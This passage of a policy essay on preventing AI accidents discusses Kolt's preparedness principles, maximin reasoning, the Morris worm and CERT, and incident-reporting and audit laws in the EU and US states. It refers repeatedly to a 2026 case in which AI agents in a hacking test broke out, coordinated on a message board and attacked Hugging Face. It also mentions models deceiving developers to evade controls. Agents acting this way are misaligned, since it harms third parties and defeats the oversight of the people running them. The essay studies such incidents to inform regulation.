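Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb for disasters that hardly anyone predicts and that seem obvious afterwards. He expects little help from the market, because the companies that build AI don't bear the cost when harm spreads across society. He proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, make rules that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new strategies, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

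Kolt argues that even if regulators can't predict accidents, they can collect information early. They could test leading models themselves, require companies to disclose audits, and protect or reward whistleblowers. He wants to avoid the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology is easy to control only before people understand its effects. In 2024 he noted that a public database recorded incidents with deployed AI, but that no equivalent existed for incidents during research and development. The Hugging Face attack was an incident of the second kind, since nearly all the agents were running on an unreleased model in a test.

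His most concrete proposal is an experiment in which regulators would offer money to people who find flaws in high-risk systems, and compare what they learn with what existing incident reports provide. They would randomly assign participants to different rewards, plant flaws in several systems, and count how many the participants find. This would give regulators evidence about their own rules, which few other proposals do. However, it works only for dangers that are common enough to count, so a trial could show which reward uncovers the most flaws, but not whether uncovering them prevents a disaster that might happen once in fifty years.

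Kolt disagrees with Barkett and colleagues about who should pay for oversight. Kolt sees promise in letting private auditing firms compete for AI companies' business under goals set by the government, because competition could produce better audits. But auditors who need a company's business may compete by being lenient. The 737 MAX is a warning about such closeness between overseer and company, which is why Barkett and colleagues want oversight funded another way.

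Kolt also rejects the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean safety at all costs. He prefers to draw on the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose officials must decide whether to let an AI agent run electricity grids. In the invented numbers below, forbidding the agent causes a loss of 5 because the agent would have prevented some blackouts.

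| Policy | Result if the agent works | Result if the agent fails badly |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it everywhere | +10 | −1,000 |
| Allow it in one region | +1 | −100 |
| Forbid it | −5 | −5 |

If officials knew the chance of a bad failure, they could compare the average outcomes of their options. They would allow the agent everywhere if the chance were below about 1 percent, allow it in one region if it were between 1 and 6 percent, and forbid it above that. Maximin forbids the agent even if the chance of failure is one in a million. Unlike strict precaution, though, it takes into account the losses from forbidding the agent, so it would allow the agent in one region if forbidding it caused blackout losses of 200.

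The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt relies on, considers maximin a poor guide to most policy and defends it only where nobody can estimate the probabilities. Kolt's own principle is milder and only gives the worst case more weight. If officials counted the harm from a failure twice, they would forbid the agent when its chance of failure exceeded about 3 percent, instead of 6. The extra weight suits his subject because estimates for unprecedented events deserve little trust.

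### Building the capacity to respond

The Foundation for American Innovation draws its lesson from the Morris worm. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it copy itself until the infected computers were too slow to use. Morris considered releasing another worm to stop it, but realized he had lost control. Overnight, administrators at several universities and a NASA center analyzed the program and improvised a defence. Most of them didn't know each other, and their response worked because a few happened to have each other's phone numbers.

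Five days later, officials and researchers met to review what had happened and agreed that somebody needed to be in charge. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), founded at Carnegie Mellon University five weeks after the worm. It started with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent team. Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who studied incident response from 1989 to 2005, argue that the hardest problem was trust between the teams, not technology.

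The Foundation concludes that the AI industry should start building such a network now. It warns that banning whole categories of experiments could hold back progress without making anyone safer. The history is good evidence for starting early. A trusted intermediary might also have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face had traces of the attackers and OpenAI had records of its agents, but for days neither company knew that the two were connected.

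The history is much weaker evidence against bans, because the Foundation gives no example of one that failed. If accidents are inevitable, regulators should prepare for them, but they can still try to prevent some of them. Responding to an accident also requires that there be something left to repair. After the Morris worm, administrators could clean and restart the clogged computers, and Morris's intentions were easy to establish. The Foundation itself points out that hostile groups won't explain their methods, and that there may not be another seventeen years to build the institutions.

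### Giving up some uses

Perrow proposed abandoning technologies that could cause a catastrophe and have cheap alternatives. None of the authors who apply his theory to AI proposes giving up AI altogether. Maas says that the risk of normal accidents can't be designed out without losing many of AI's benefits, but he recommends limiting AI rather than abandoning it.

Dobbe comes closest to Perrow's conclusion by advising simpler models for many safety-critical tasks, although he reaches it through Leveson's ideas. His advice applies Perrow's test to each use separately. A general-purpose model would fail the test if it ran a reactor, because a reactor can cause a catastrophe and engineers already have simpler control software, but it would pass if it drafted letters. Dietterich similarly advises keeping AI out of settings where the surrounding organization can't become reliable, though he looks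 at the organization instead of the alternatives.

Perrow's answer is more practical for AI than for nuclear power, since society can judge uses of AI one at a time, refusing the dangerous ones and keeping the rest. Enforcement is harder, however, because a company can connect a model to its equipment in an afternoon, whereas nobody can build a reactor in secret. The regulators who already license reactors, railways and hospitals are probably best placed to enforce a refusal, because they inspect the equipment that the model would control.

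### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen transparency and reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds both in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all target developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable general-purpose models.

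| Jurisdiction | Incident reports | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No general duty for model makers; the voluntary code asks for outside evaluation in some cases |
| California | Within 15 days, since January 2026 | No duty; the state regulates who may audit |
| New York | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No duty; a new research center will evaluate AI systems |
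| Illinois | A similar duty, from January 2027 | Every year, from 2028 |

The US has no equivalent federal law. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the administration favours voluntary measures, and bills that would require audits and incident reports have not passed.

In 2024, Kolt criticized the EU's proposed reporting rules for leaving out general-purpose systems and relying on companies to report themselves. The final Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, but the European and American rules are still based on self-reporting. New York also lets members of the public report suspected incidents, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

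New York's RAISE Act is aimed at catastrophes. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so the attack would not qualify on that ground. California's law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether agents that broke out of a hacking test fit that description.

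The deadline would have made little difference in that case. New York's 72 hours start when a company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. An outside warning in late June, when staff found the agents' message board, might have prevented the attack, but nobody had yet suffered the kind of harm that triggers a report.

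The reporting duties differ from the aviation program that Barkett and colleagues want to copy, which collects near misses from individuals and gives them immunity. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to be candid, but other developers can't learn from reports they don't see. The EU's AI Office comes closest to being an independent investigator because it can demand information and evaluate models. Unlike the NTSB, it is also the regulator, so it might have to investigate its own mistakes.

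Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, but those checks could miss the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety policy even if the policy is weak, and Stelling and colleagues found most of the published policies weak.

California will require independent AI auditors to register with the state and will bar them from having financial ties that would impair their judgement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Companies don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their legal liability, so they have a reason to pay for audits and perhaps to prefer lenient ones.

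The largest gap concerns the organizations that use AI. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under New York's developer duties. Yet these organizations often decide how much slack a system has and how many other systems it connects to. The EU is the exception, because its rules for high-risk systems will also cover organizations that use them. Those rules will require human oversight, which has the weaknesses that Maas and Kolt describe.

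| Proposal | Closest counterpart in these laws |
|---|---|
| Incident reports (Maas; Barkett and colleagues) | Enacted in all four places, mainly for severe harm |
| No-fault reports of near misses (Barkett and colleagues) | None |
| Independent accident investigation (Barkett and colleagues) | Partial: the EU's AI Office has some of the powers |
| Outside evaluation (Barkett and colleagues; Kolt) | Compliance audits in Illinois; voluntary elsewhere |
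| Information about risks during development (Kolt) | Partial: New York wants a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Slack, speed limits and varied AI (Maas) | None for AI in general; stock markets have circuit breakers |
| Safety rules for the whole system (Dobbe) | Partial: the EU's rules for high-risk systems |
| Randomized trials of regulations (Kolt) | None |
| A response network like CERT (Foundation for American Innovation) | None, although state offices will receive reports |
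| Refusing uses that are prone to catastrophic accidents (Perrow; Dobbe) | None; the EU bans some uses, such as manipulation, for other reasons |

Lawmakers have enacted measures that make companies disclose more, but few that would change how people build and connect AI systems. Disclosure is easier to legislate because officials can require a report without knowing what a safe system looks like.

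California may go further. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the leading companies, which would come close to what Barkett and colleagues want, and of creating a government-verified "kill switch" for AI. Stopping a model is a sensible last resort when agents are attacking someone, but many customers may depend on the same model. A switch that turned it off everywhere would create a common-mode failure by design, so a hospital or grid operator would need a tested way to work without the model before anyone could use the switch safely.
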